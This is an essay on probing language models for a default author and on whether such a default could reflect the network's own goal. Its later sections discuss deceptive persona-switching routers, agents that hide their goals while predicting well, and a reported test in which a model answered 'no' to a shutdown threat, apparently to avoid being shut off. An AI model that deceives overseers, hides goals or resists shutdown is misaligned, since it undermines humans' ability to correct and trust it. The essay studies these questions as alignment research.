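A model's output often doesn't show clearly which author the model assumes. The model may choose a survey answer because it is biased towards the letter A, or blunder at chess because the position is unfamiliar. If a model's activations encode a probability for each possible author, researchers could read the default from them before the model writes anything. The clearest evidence that networks encode such probabilities comes from artificial data, for which an experimenter can calculate the correct values.

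### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins, tosses it many times and writes down the results. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. The person picks the first coin 60% of the time. A network is trained on thousands of these records, none of which says which coin produced it, so the coin corresponds to an unnamed author.

Before the first toss, the probability of the first coin is 0.6. The probability of heads is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and the first coin contributes 0.54 of it. So after heads, the probability of the first coin rises to 0.54/0.74, or 0.73. The probability of tails is 0.26, and the first coin contributes 0.06 of it, so after tails the probability of the first coin falls to 0.23. An ideal predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden sources, which here are the two coins.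 The default is the initial belief state, 0.6 and 0.4, which becomes 0.73 and 0.27 after heads.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether networks encode belief states. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit a token with each move. The two coins are a special case in which the state never changes. For each token x, a matrix T(x) gives the probability of emitting x while moving from any state to any other. When x appears, an ideal predictor again applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its belief state by T(x) and rescaling the result to add up to 1.

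One of their sources has three hidden states. Each belief state is then a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, and the points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal. For every sequence, Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations at the end of the network and fitted a single linear map from them to the three probabilities:

belief state ≈ W × activations + c

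The map reproduced the fractal even when it was fitted on only 20% of the sequences and tested on the rest. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

As a control, they shuffled the belief states among the sequences before fitting the map, which then sent every sequence to the centre of the triangle. This supports the fractal result but makes the default hard to read, because the centre is also the correct initial belief for this source. The coin example has the same problem. A regression that finds nothing useful in the activations predicts the average of its targets, and the belief after one toss averages 0.74 × 0.73 + 0.26 × 0.23 = 0.6. A probe that reads 0.6 before the first toss may therefore be right or may have found nothing. Only readings after a toss can show that the probe works, by moving to 0.73 after heads and 0.23 after tails.

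The coin example doesn't require a probe, because the belief can be calculated from the output alone. If the belief in the first coin is b, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.4b. But two authors can begin a text in the same way and diverge later. Shai and colleagues tested this kind of case with a source that has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the states in the activations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This worked only with the activations of all layers combined, because the last layer no longer contained the full geometry. Examining only the last layer might therefore miss anything the network had inferred about an author that didn't affect the next word.

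An exact predictor updates its belief one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention collects information from all earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how small one-layer networks get around this. The attention step starts from the initial belief and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence. The rest of the layer then turns the sum into something close to the exact belief. In the coin example, each heads would add 0.13 and each tails would subtract 0.37:

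| Tosses so far | Exact belief in the first coin | Initial belief plus separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Heads | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Tails | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Heads, heads | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Heads, tails | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Tails, tails | 0.06 | −0.14 |

A probe placed right after the attention step could give an impossible probability, such as −0.14, even if the network's final predictions were fine.

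The sources in these experiments also had hidden states that kept changing, so the correction for a token faded with distance. An author usually stays the same throughout a document, so an early clue about the author should keep its full weight. The initial belief about a source that keeps changing is the long-run share of time it spends in each state, but if a source never changes, only the mix of sources in the training text can determine that belief.

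### From coins to language

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closest to repeating the coin experiment with ordinary-looking text. The base model Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable steered it in one of eight unrelated directions, switching about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter network on the text alone and compared a linear probe on its activations with an ideal observer given the exact process that generated the text. The probe accounted for 49% of the variation in the observer's probabilities. It identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, versus 76.2% for the observer and 12.5% for guessing.

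A control network in the same experiment trained only on text that Gemma wrote without steering, yet a probe on its activations still identified the steering direction more often than chance. The eight directions corresponded to features of ordinary language, so any network trained on ordinary text would represent them to some extent. An accurate probe therefore shows that the activations contain information related to a label, but not that the network tracks that label as a hidden variable.

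Researchers have found beliefs about things other than authors in larger models trained on real text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve, and probes identified which of nine averages the numbers had with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) asked a language model after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes on activations from the story alone predicted the model's ratings, and steering shifted those ratings. The probes' targets were the model's own answers because nobody can calculate the correct probability that a story is sad.

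Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states without deciding beforehand what they would be about. Levinson looked for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can also arise if several features each cover a different part of it and the model never represents a mixture. So Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed, and none of three groups made from random features did.

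The candidates most like author variables failed this test. One separated instructional, promotional and metadata text, and another separated conversational from formal, technical writing. The strongest candidate separated first-, second- and third-person texts. Of its 10,536 most extreme examples, 8,258 were near the second-person corner, but a different model could rarely recognise those texts as second-person. Levinson suggests that this corner may be a common default state, but the evidence is thin. Steering with this group succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 36% for one of the random groups.

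An author has many properties, such as age, politics and skill. In theory, a network can store its estimates of independent variables separately, which takes far fewer dimensions than storing every combination. By the formula in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), five variables with three values each need 10 dimensions instead of 243. But an author's properties are rarely independent, and *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes directions that overlap and share information in existing language models. A probe for an author's age could therefore respond partly to education or date of writing.

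The full belief-state geometry has solid support in small networks trained on artificial data. In language models it has partial support, for numbers, moods and perhaps grammatical person. None of these experiments measured the probabilities a large model assigns to a text's possible authors.

### Measuring an author variable in a large model

Since nobody can calculate the correct belief about a real author, researchers have to rely on texts by known authors. To find out whether a base model assumes an expert or a novice programmer, for example, they could proceed as follows:

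1. Collect programs by experts and by novices.
2. Run each program through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear probe to tell the groups apart, or subtract the average activations for novices from the average for experts.
4. Apply the probe, or measure the position along the difference vector, for prompts that fit both groups.
5. Add the vector to the model's activations and check whether its programs become more expert.

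If the experts in the collection mostly use C and the novices mostly use Python, the probe may detect the programming language instead of expertise. Testing the probe on a language absent from its training data would reveal this. Another useful check is to train the same probe on an untrained network, as Karvonen did with chess.

The proportions in the collection also affect the probe's reading. If 80% of the programs are by novices, a well-calibrated probe that extracts no information about the author from the activations will give novices a probability of 80%, which is just the sampling ratio. With equal groups, such a probe gives 50%, so any clear departure from 50% must come from the activations. Even then, a reading of 90% means that nine in ten programs in the collection with similar activations were by novices. The model may give novices a different probability when it predicts the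 next token.

Ambiguous prompts are also usually short. Testing the probe on shortened versions of the labelled programs would show how many tokens it needs.

Steering can show that a direction affects the output, as the skill vector did in chess. But many vectors change a model's output if they are large enough, so the vector should be compared with random ones of the same length. Levinson's random groups show how well these can do. Steering also doesn't reveal what the model assumed beforehand. If the vector turns a model's programs into expert ones, the model may have assumed a novice author before or may have been undecided. Steering in both directions would help, because a model that already assumed a novice should change little when steered further that way. But a lack of change could also mean that the model had reached the limits of its ability or that the vector was too small.

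### What a middling reading means

Suppose a probe for political views returns 0 for conservative authors and 1 for liberal ones, and it returns 0.5 after a near-empty prompt. As with survey answers, the 0.5 could mean a moderate author or an even split between a liberal and a conservative. It could also mean that the activations at that point contain nothing about politics.

A small clue can distinguish these cases. Suppose liberals use the next word three times as often as conservatives do, and moderates use it twice as often as conservatives. If the model had split its probability evenly between liberal and conservative, the split becomes 75 to 25 and the reading rises to 0.75. If it had instead given moderate 90% and the other two 5% each, the probabilities become 7.5% liberal, 90% moderate and 2.5% conservative. Counting a moderate as 0.5, the reading rises only to 0.525. If the activations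 contain nothing about politics, the reading stays at 0.5.

| What the activations encode | Reading before the clue | Reading after the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly a moderate | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Liberal or conservative, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Nothing about politics | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In practice, noise could easily hide a change of 0.025, so it would take several clues to distinguish the first row from the last.

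A probe with more than one direction may also help. Sarfati and colleagues took Llama's activations for numbers averaging 300 and moved them halfway, in a straight line, towards the activations for numbers averaging 700. The resulting predictions centred on 500, as expected, but were spread much more widely than usual. The activations for different averages form a curve, so the straight line missed the activations for a true average of 500.

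If political views have a similar geometry, the model represents a moderate author differently from uncertainty about the author's politics, but a probe that measures only position between conservative and liberal gives both the same reading. Training the probe on moderates as a third group could distinguish the two cases. Researchers often leave out the middle group, as Karvonen did with typical chess players, because the extremes are easier to separate.

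In the same experiments, when the average of the numbers suddenly changed from 300 to 700, Llama's predicted average adjusted quickly, but its predictions remained too spread out for about 300 tokens. A probe for the average alone would have missed this uncertainty and made the model look settled too early.

Sampling many texts from the same prompt provides a separate check, since an even split should produce some consistently liberal texts and some consistently conservative ones. But a split in the texts doesn't prove that the activations encoded one before sampling began, because the first few sampled tokens may have determined the author's politics. A flat probe reading is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it could be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

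### The first token

A probe is least useful at the first position, although that is the obvious place to look for a default because no real evidence has arrived yet. In the standard attention equations, which Piotrowski and colleagues set out, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so the first position has only its own token. If that is the fixed token that opens every document, its activations are identical for every text the model processes, and a probe has no differences between texts to learn from.

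The first position is usually also the model's attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* explains the sink as a way to keep information from different tokens from mixing too much. In a model trained without an opening token, a slightly weaker sink forms on whatever token comes first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* also describes sinks in such models, so leaving the token out doesn't avoid the problem.

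According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), activations at the first position are unusually large, while the values that other positions receive from it are unusually small. A probe trained at ordinary positions could therefore return an extreme number at the first position only because the activations there are large. The small values suggest that the first position passes on little content of any kind, including about the author.

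Researchers disagree about whether the attention sink passes on anything important. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions one account in which the sink lets attention do nothing and another in which it encodes global information that shapes the output. In a text model, information at a fixed opening token can't be about the current text, but it could be about texts in general, including a default author. In some models, however, this information couldn't be stored only at the first position. Mistral's attention covers only a moving window of recent tokens, so later positions lose direct access to the start.

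In the coin example, the possible beliefs after one toss average out to the initial belief, which suggests a way around the problem. Researchers could give a model many different first words, read the author variable after each one, and average the readings, weighting each by the probability the model gives that word. With an ideal predictor and an accurate probe, this average would equal the default, so no reading at the opening token would be needed. Falck and colleagues found that language models roughly satisfy this averaging rule over short continuations, so the method might work for a single word. The probe would still have to be accurate after one word of text, which would be hard to achieve.

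Researchers can also change the activations at the first position and see whether the model starts to write as a different author. If it does, that position can influence the author, though a large enough disturbance might also just damage the attention sink.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

*The Assistant Axis* is the most direct attempt to find a default speaker in activations, although the default it finds is that of post-trained models. The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and bard. For each role, each of three post-trained models answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers per model. A judge model checked which answers fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a vector for the role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation when a model answers as itself, minus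 the average of the vectors for roles it fully adopted.

The roles differed most along a dimension that nearly matched this axis, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the consultant end of this dimension but closer to the middle on the other main ones. A position near the middle could mean any of the things described above. Its position near the consultant end is easier to interpret, because a model undecided among all the roles should not be there.

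Steering confirmed that the axis affects which character the model plays. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to play a debugger and asked its name, the answer was Qwen. With its activations steered away from the Assistant, the answer was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering Llama and Gemma very strongly produced a mystical, theatrical style. This may be because the activations left their normal range, as in the experiment with halfway averages, so it isn't good evidence that the models assume a mystical author without the Assistant persona.

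The researchers then took the axis calculated from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models continued three openings about purpose, such as "My job is to", and two about character, such as "I would describe myself as". For each opening and steering strength, the researchers sampled 400 completions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

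Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or similar helpful professionals, and significantly fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The researchers conclude that the axis derives mainly from helpful human characters that the base models already represent, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

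The completions without steering matter most for identifying a base model's default, but the paper shows them only as points in a chart and doesn't state the percentages. The drop in religious speakers implies that there were a fair number of them without steering. The ten categories for purpose included medicine, coaching and family roles, but none for an AI system, so a base model that continued "My purpose is to" as a chatbot would probably have been counted as "other". The researchers chose the categories after summarising the completions, which suggests that chatbots were rare, but the results don't show how rare. The openings also exclude many authors, since few encyclopedia articles begin with "My job is to".

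An axis taken from a post-trained model measures how far a speaker is from the Assistant, which may not be an important distinction in a base model. Two base-model authors could differ greatly in age, politics or skill and still have the same position on the axis. The result also depends on which 275 roles the researchers included. They tried the main dimension of difference between roles as an alternative axis, but in Llama 3.1 70B it didn't clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, and the steering results were ambiguous.

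The axis seems to correspond to something in base models. When the researchers ran the post-trained Gemma's role-play answers through its base version, the main dimensions of difference between roles were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model distinguishes much the same characters when it reads finished text, but not which of them it assumes when there is no text to read. To find out, researchers would need to measure the base model's position on the axis after many near-empty prompts and compare it with the positions for texts by known human authors. The same measurement could also track how fine-tuning shifts a model's persona.

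### Turning activations into words

A probe can detect only a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. If a base model's default author were a bored teenager writing a product review, a probe for political views would not reveal that. Methods that translate activations into words depend less on what the researcher chose to look for.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces one called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It starts from the question of how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces, both immediately and later in the text. The effect differs between contexts, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts similar to pre-training text. The result for each layer is a matrix J, which they apply to the activations h:

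lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the map the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that these activations would tend to make the model produce in an average context. The words need not appear in the text or be likely to come next.

The researchers used the lens to compare a post-trained model with its own base model. In one prompt, a user reports having taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and adds that "all my pain is gone". The dose was 1,000 mg in one version, which is normal, and 8,000 mg in the other, which is a dangerous overdose. They applied the lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything:

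| Model | After 1,000 mg | After 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |
| Post-trained | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

The two models give similar replies in these comparisons, so the base model has some knowledge of the danger, but it tends to represent such reactions only once the Assistant's turn begins. The researchers found the same pattern in nine prompts where a user mentions a bereavement while asking a practical question. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both models during the reply, but they ranked higher in the post-trained model while the models were reading the user's message.

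In a chat with the post-trained model, activations at the user's words already contain the Assistant's reaction to them. A probe for the assumed author might therefore pick up the Assistant's knowledge or caution, which a researcher could mistake for the user's. This mistake seems less likely with the base model, but its words, "pain" and "now," would fit almost any author of that sentence.

Other results come closer to identifying a speaker. The researchers told the models to play one of 40 characters, such as a cynic or a poet, and applied the lens at the "Assistant" label before the reply. In the post-trained model, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high, but not when the instructions said the assistant was Claude. They never ranked high in the base model. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the post-trained model registers the character as a departure from its usual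 one, which would mean that its default persists in some form while it plays someone else. The words could also reflect a learned habit of adding disclaimers to role-play. In a different post-trained model, the lens showed "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot" at the start of replies to ordinary questions, though the chat format had already labelled the speaker.

The lens is reliable only after roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it covers only single-token concepts, so "retired chemistry teacher" could appear in the list only in pieces. The lens may also miss information about an author that the model uses but is not disposed to put into words, such as a preference for short sentences. And the list doesn't show what each word describes. If "doctor" ranked high after a near-empty prompt, it could refer to the author, a character or the likely topic.

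Like a probe with fixed labels, the lens always returns an answer, even if the activations contain nothing about an author. A reader that writes whole sentences would be riskier, because it would itself be a language model. Without information about the author in the activations, it could fall back on its own default and give a plausible description of, say, a middle-aged programmer. Giving it activations from unrelated texts, or random activations of the same size, would test for this. If it still described the same programmer, the description would be the reader's own default.

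## Whether a stable default would be the network's own goal

Suppose researchers found that a base model nearly always writes as a Python programmer after a near-empty prompt, and that a well-tested probe detects the same author in its activations. They would know the model's default author but not why it is the default. Python programmers may be common in the training text. Or the network may have a goal of its own that leads it to produce them, which is a much stranger claim and needs a definition before anyone can test it.

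### What would count as an own goal

Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. People also use "goal" more loosely. A commenter on *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, a 2023 forum post by Robert_AIZI, separates two senses. In the behavioral sense, a network has the goal of predicting text if its parts have the effect of predicting text well. In the mechanistic sense, it has a goal only if it maintains an internal representation of a target and makes decisions by comparing that target with its situation. Saying that a network has a goal in the mechanistic sense is a substantive claim about what is inside it and how it will act in new situations.

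A text predictor would have a goal of its own, in the mechanistic sense, if it had a preference over outcomes that affected its output whichever author it was imitating, and that persisted even when it made the predictions less accurate. In the example, the preferred outcome might be that more people use Python.

Each part of the definition excludes something. A filter that removes sexual content from every author's writing reduces accuracy somewhat and works across authors, but it doesn't aim at an outcome. A Python evangelist in a story aims at an outcome, but that aim disappears when the story turns to someone else. The goal "predict the next token well" doesn't count because it never reduces accuracy.

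A formula makes the cost in accuracy more precise. Let p(t | x) be the probability that an unbiased predictor gives to token t after the text x, and let U(t) be a score for the outcome that t leads to. A network with an own goal would then give probabilities q of roughly this form:

q(t | x) ∝ p(t | x) × exp(λ × U(t))

Here λ is the strength of the preference, and at λ = 0 the network only predicts. If two continuations are equally likely and the preference multiplies the odds of one by 1.5, the network gives them 60% and 40%, and its average loss at that token rises from 0.693 to 0.714. Training pushes against any such rise. But if the preference affects only one token in a thousand, it adds about 0.00002 to the average loss. Nobody would notice that increase, and training might not remove it.

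### Why a stable default isn't enough

Robert_AIZI asks whether anyone can show that a language model has a "real goal" that it works towards across all the characters it plays. An AI with such a goal might play many characters but always nudge the world towards more paperclips, much as a human actor might perform every part in whatever way will bring fame.

A stable default can look like the evidence Robert_AIZI wants. The same author turns up after many unrelated prompts, so the prompts can't explain it and the cause must lie in the network. A lasting tendency to produce one kind of author then looks like a preference for that author.

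Even if a default author is stored in the weights and stays the same from prompt to prompt, it doesn't follow that the default is the network's own goal. A learned prior has both properties too, and a loaded die keeps landing on six without having a goal. Stability can also have other causes. Greedy decoding picks the same author every time from a nearly even split, and a bias towards the first answer option can look like a political opinion. If a network's architecture makes it process the first position in an unusual way, it will do so at the start of every text.

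A prior and a preference can even produce the same default. If 70% of the relevant training documents are by Python programmers and 30% by Fortran programmers, a network that only predicts will give a Python programmer a probability of 70%. If the documents are split evenly, a network with a preference that multiplies the odds of a Python programmer by 7/3 will also give 70%. Researchers can't tell these two networks apart with near-empty prompts, however many they use, so they have to change something else.

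### What each explanation predicts

| What changes | Prior over authors | Own goal | Artefact of format or decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of authors in the training text | Default matches the new mix | Default is off the mix in the preferred direction | Default may hardly move |
| Evidence against the default author | Default falls as Bayes' rule requires | Default may fall by the same factor | Default often stops at a floor |
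| The prompt names a different author | Default's traits disappear | Lean persists in the new author's text | Lean persists until the format changes |
| Only the consequences of a choice | Output stays the same | Output shifts towards the preferred outcome | Output stays the same |

A default that changes with the mix of documents could still reflect a goal of the network's own. If researchers halve the number of documents by Python programmers, the odds in the first network fall from 7:3 to 3.5:3, and the default falls from 70% to 54%. In the second network, the mix changes from even to 1:2, the preference again multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the default also falls to 54%. Researchers can distinguish the two networks by using equal numbers of documents, which should put the default at 50% in the first and 70% in the second.

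Even a gap of that size could have other causes. For example, one kind of author may be easier for the network to learn. A goal could also come from the training text, and then changing the mix of text would change both the goal and the prior.

We can predict the effect of contrary evidence more precisely. Suppose the default is 70% Python and the prompt then includes a remark about punched cards that a Fortran programmer is ten times more likely to make than a Python programmer. The weights become 0.7 × 1 for Python and 0.3 × 10 for Fortran, so the probability of a Python programmer falls to 0.7/3.7, or about 19%. A second remark of the same strength should reduce it to about 2%.

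If the default stays well above 19%, something other than the prior is keeping it there, but that need not be a goal. The network might give evidence too little weight, as Bigelow and colleagues found with personas, or part of its output might not depend on the evidence at all. The table compares an ideal predictor with two networks. One counts only half of each remark's log odds. The other outputs Python 40% of the time regardless of the text and otherwise follows Bayes' rule from even odds.

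| Remarks about punched cards | Ideal predictor | Half weight | Fixed 40% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 19% | 42% | 45% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 7% | 40% |

After one remark, the last two networks are almost indistinguishable. After three, only the network with the fixed share is still near 40%. A bias towards an answer option would produce such a floor. The network whose preference multiplies the odds by 7/3 would follow the ideal column exactly, so a network can pass this test and still have a goal.

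The tenfold figure also has to be right for the network in question. Researchers could check it by naming each author in turn and comparing the probabilities the network gives the remark. They should use independent remarks, because two jokes about the same deck of cards are hardly more evidence than one.

Specifying a different author in the prompt is a stronger test of whether the network has its own goal. If the prompt is clearly a letter from a Fortran devotee, the proportion of Python programmers no longer matters, and an unbiased predictor will argue for Fortran as well as the devotee would. A network with the goal of getting more people to use Python might argue slightly less well. A fair comparison needs letters from equally passionate devotees of both languages, because the network may just know more about Python.

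### Changing only the consequences

In the last test, the author and the situation stay the same, and only the result of a choice changes. A narrator tosses a fair coin to decide which programming language a company will adopt. The narrator can't control the coin, so an unbiased predictor should give heads the same probability whether heads means Python or Fortran. Marks and colleagues ran a test of this form on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

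The consequence must be one that the character can't know about or can't affect. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, has a thought experiment about this. A model is certain that it will be shut off forever unless its next token is "no", but the character it is playing would reply with a line from a Rick Astley song. The post predicts that the model will begin the song and be shut off.

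A reader tried it on ChatGPT with instructions describing a huge fan of Astley who answers everything with the lyrics, then threatened to shut the model down unless it output "no". The model output "no" about two thirds of the time. This result can't distinguish the network's goals from the character's, because the character knew everything the network knew. The network may have been trying to preserve itself, but as others pointed out, the model may instead have taken the threat as an order to ignore the earlier instructions, or predicted that a threatened character would give in. It may also have been completing a familiar comic routine in which someone refuses until threatened and then immediately obeys.

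Fiction causes a further problem, because novelists decide how their characters' coins land. If a base model's default author likes happy endings, coin flips in the model's text will tend to produce happy outcomes, and the preference will belong to the imagined author, not the network. Repeating the test with an author who likes tragedies, or with a dry laboratory record, would show whether the model still favors those outcomes.

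### From simulation engine to masked agent

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where a post-trained AI assistant's goals come from, but don't commit to any one of them.

On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. In the strict form of this view, post-training only changes what the network predicts about the Assistant, as new evidence would. A looser form also allows simple additions, such as a content filter. On this view, a stable default is just a prior, perhaps revised by post-training.

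On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to use. For example, a network that developers train to keep users engaged might learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even if none of the personas had that aim, and its usual author would be whichever persona worked best in training. Marks and colleagues expect a router's goal to be fairly predictable from the post-training and perhaps to fail in unfamiliar settings.

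They also describe how a router could deceive without any dishonest persona. In one example, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A study of either persona's honesty would miss the switch, but a study of when the author changes might catch it.

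There may also be another persona between the network and the Assistant, playing the Assistant as an actor plays a part. A faithful actor keeps its own aims out of the performance, while an unfaithful one might play Hamlet and have the prince call for higher salaries for actors. Or the network may be simulating a whole story, in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupt because that is what happens in such stories. In both cases the extra goals come from human writing, so by the definition above they would count as an author's goals unless they persisted when the author changed.

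The most extreme view is that the network is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant, and that it could override the Assistant or stop playing it entirely. The shoggoth, a tentacled monster from fiction, has become a popular image for language models seen this way.

Training can produce goal-directed behavior without any persona to copy. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning from random starting weights, with no human games to imitate. They give two reasons why language models may be different. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has. And since the base model can already simulate many goal-directed characters, adapting one of them is an easier way to fit the post-training data than building a new agent. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms,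 wings and flippers.

The evidence for the first reason is mixed. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect this reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. But post-training grew a lot during 2025, and they didn't find that personas became a worse guide to assistants' behavior over that year.

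They see evidence against strong shoggoth views in the ordinary text that post-trained models write outside chats, which usually shows no more sign of a coherent goal than a base model's text does.

Neither reason applies to a base model, though, because it has had no post-training. In a footnote, Marks and colleagues set aside what they call especially extreme views, on which even a base model is an agent that operates a predictive model for its own ends. Explaining a base model's default as the network's own goal would require such a view. Setting these views aside is reasonable in an essay about assistants, but it means the essay doesn't argue against them for base models.

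### Whether planning requires goals

Much of that argument took place in the comments on *No, really, it predicts next tokens*. The post holds that characters can have goals while the network only predicts. One commenter objects that a network able to plan for any character must contain a planner, and that the planner will have goals of its own.

The objection starts from hard tasks, such as naming the best move in a chess position, which seem to require something like search or planning inside the system. Training scores only the output, so it hardly constrains how the planner works or what it aims at. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans came to value reputation, honor and kindness, which began as useful rules of thumb. The commenter expects a planner inside a language model to acquire its goals in a similarly haphazard way. If an actor playing a man called John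 finds the best chess move, the skill is the actor's, and the actor doesn't have to share John's values.

The premise that training doesn't fix the form of the computation is fairly safe. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of people doing a math problem, who carry the one without feeling that they are predicting anything. A network also seems able to do a lot of planning in one pass. The commenter notes that AlphaZero, a chess program, still plays at a rating above 2,400 without its search. In *Goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, habryka and dxu point out that a brain can do only a limited amount of computing in a short time but still manages something like long-term, goal-oriented reasoning.

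But AlphaZero learned by playing to win, so its training supplied a goal. It is evidence that a single pass through the network can do the work of planning, but not that a network that learns planning by imitation also acquires a goal.

Earlier in the same thread, the post's author had given a different commenter a four-step argument against hidden goals:

1. Training has optimised the network very heavily to predict the next token, so that is what it does.
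2. A goal can affect behavior only by affecting which tokens come out.
3. A goal outside the current character would have to make the output differ from what that character would write.
4. So no goal outside the character is affecting current behavior.

This works well for text like the training text, where any such difference would have raised the loss. It doesn't cover a goal that matches good prediction on the training text but differs from it on other text.

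In reply to the objection about planning, the author suggests that all the characters could share one planning system, which takes the current character's goals, knowledge and abilities as inputs. On this view, a separate goal would be extra machinery that brings no benefit in training. The commenter answers that a planner has no clean "goal slot" for a character's goals, and that goals of its own are part of what makes it able to plan.

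Later in the exchange, the author concedes that a network may have to build a temporary model of the character and situation to predict well, and that the machinery that builds it could in principle have goals too. But the author expects those goals to concern only the next token, because pre-training never rewards a network for steering the text, which is much the same reason janus gave. The author also compares the machinery to a data center full of GPUs, which can run all sorts of agents but doesn't have their abilities or goals apart from the programs it runs.

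A commenter on Robert_AIZI's post raises a related objection, arguing that a simulator must be at least as smart as the smartest character it can simulate. The commenter also argues that once the simulator is generally intelligent, its habits of thought will turn into goals and it will be able to control every character. Robert_AIZI answers that physics is complicated enough to produce humans but doesn't have goals. The commenter replies that physics can compute every particle, whereas a network has limited resources and must choose what to model in detail. When asked for evidence, the commenter offers "nothing decisive".

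The reply about limited resources weakens the comparison with physics, but choosing what to compute requires at most a preference for good predictions. Getting from that to a preference about the world would take a further argument. The blunders of the chess model Maia-2 also fit the idea of a goal slot quite well. When given a low rating, the model played the beginner's move even though its activations contained enough information for the better one. But Maia-2 is a small model that predicts one move at a time, and the commenters are worried about much more capable systems.

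### An agent that predicts well for its own reasons

Ronny, another commenter on Robert_AIZI's post, imagines an agent that loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. Depending on their starting arrangement, the balls can emulate a mind that wants to take over their world or one that wants only a pint of chocolate ice cream. In both cases, the agent's goal is for the balls to obey the laws.

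A language model like Ronny's agent would produce default authors in exactly the proportions it had learned. It would have a goal in the mechanistic sense, but not a goal of its own as defined here, because the goal would never make its predictions worse. Someone studying its defaults could not distinguish it from a network with no goal.

The hard case is an agent that cares about outcomes in the world but predicts well for now, perhaps because bad predictions would lead training to change it. One commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* describes an agent that forms during pre-training and learns to hide for as long as the text resembles its training text, though the same commenter thinks such agents are probably absent from current models. On ordinary prompts, the agent's defaults would still follow the training mix, fall from 70% to 19% on the right evidence and ignore the consequences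 of a coin toss.

Tests for bias therefore provide almost no evidence about such an agent. Suppose a researcher starts with an 89% probability that a network has no goal of its own, 10% that it has an active goal, which affects its ordinary output, and 1% that it has a hidden one. The tests detect an active goal 95% of the time, never detect a hidden one, and never give a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability of an active goal falls to about 0.6%, while the probability of a hidden one rises slightly, to about 1.1%, and the probability of no goal rises to about 98.3%.

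Any case against the hidden agent has to come from how networks learn. *No, really, it predicts next tokens* argues that an agent that decided at every token whether to keep acting like a plain predictor would need everything a plain predictor needs, plus the machinery for deciding. Training should remove that extra machinery. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much spare capacity a network has.

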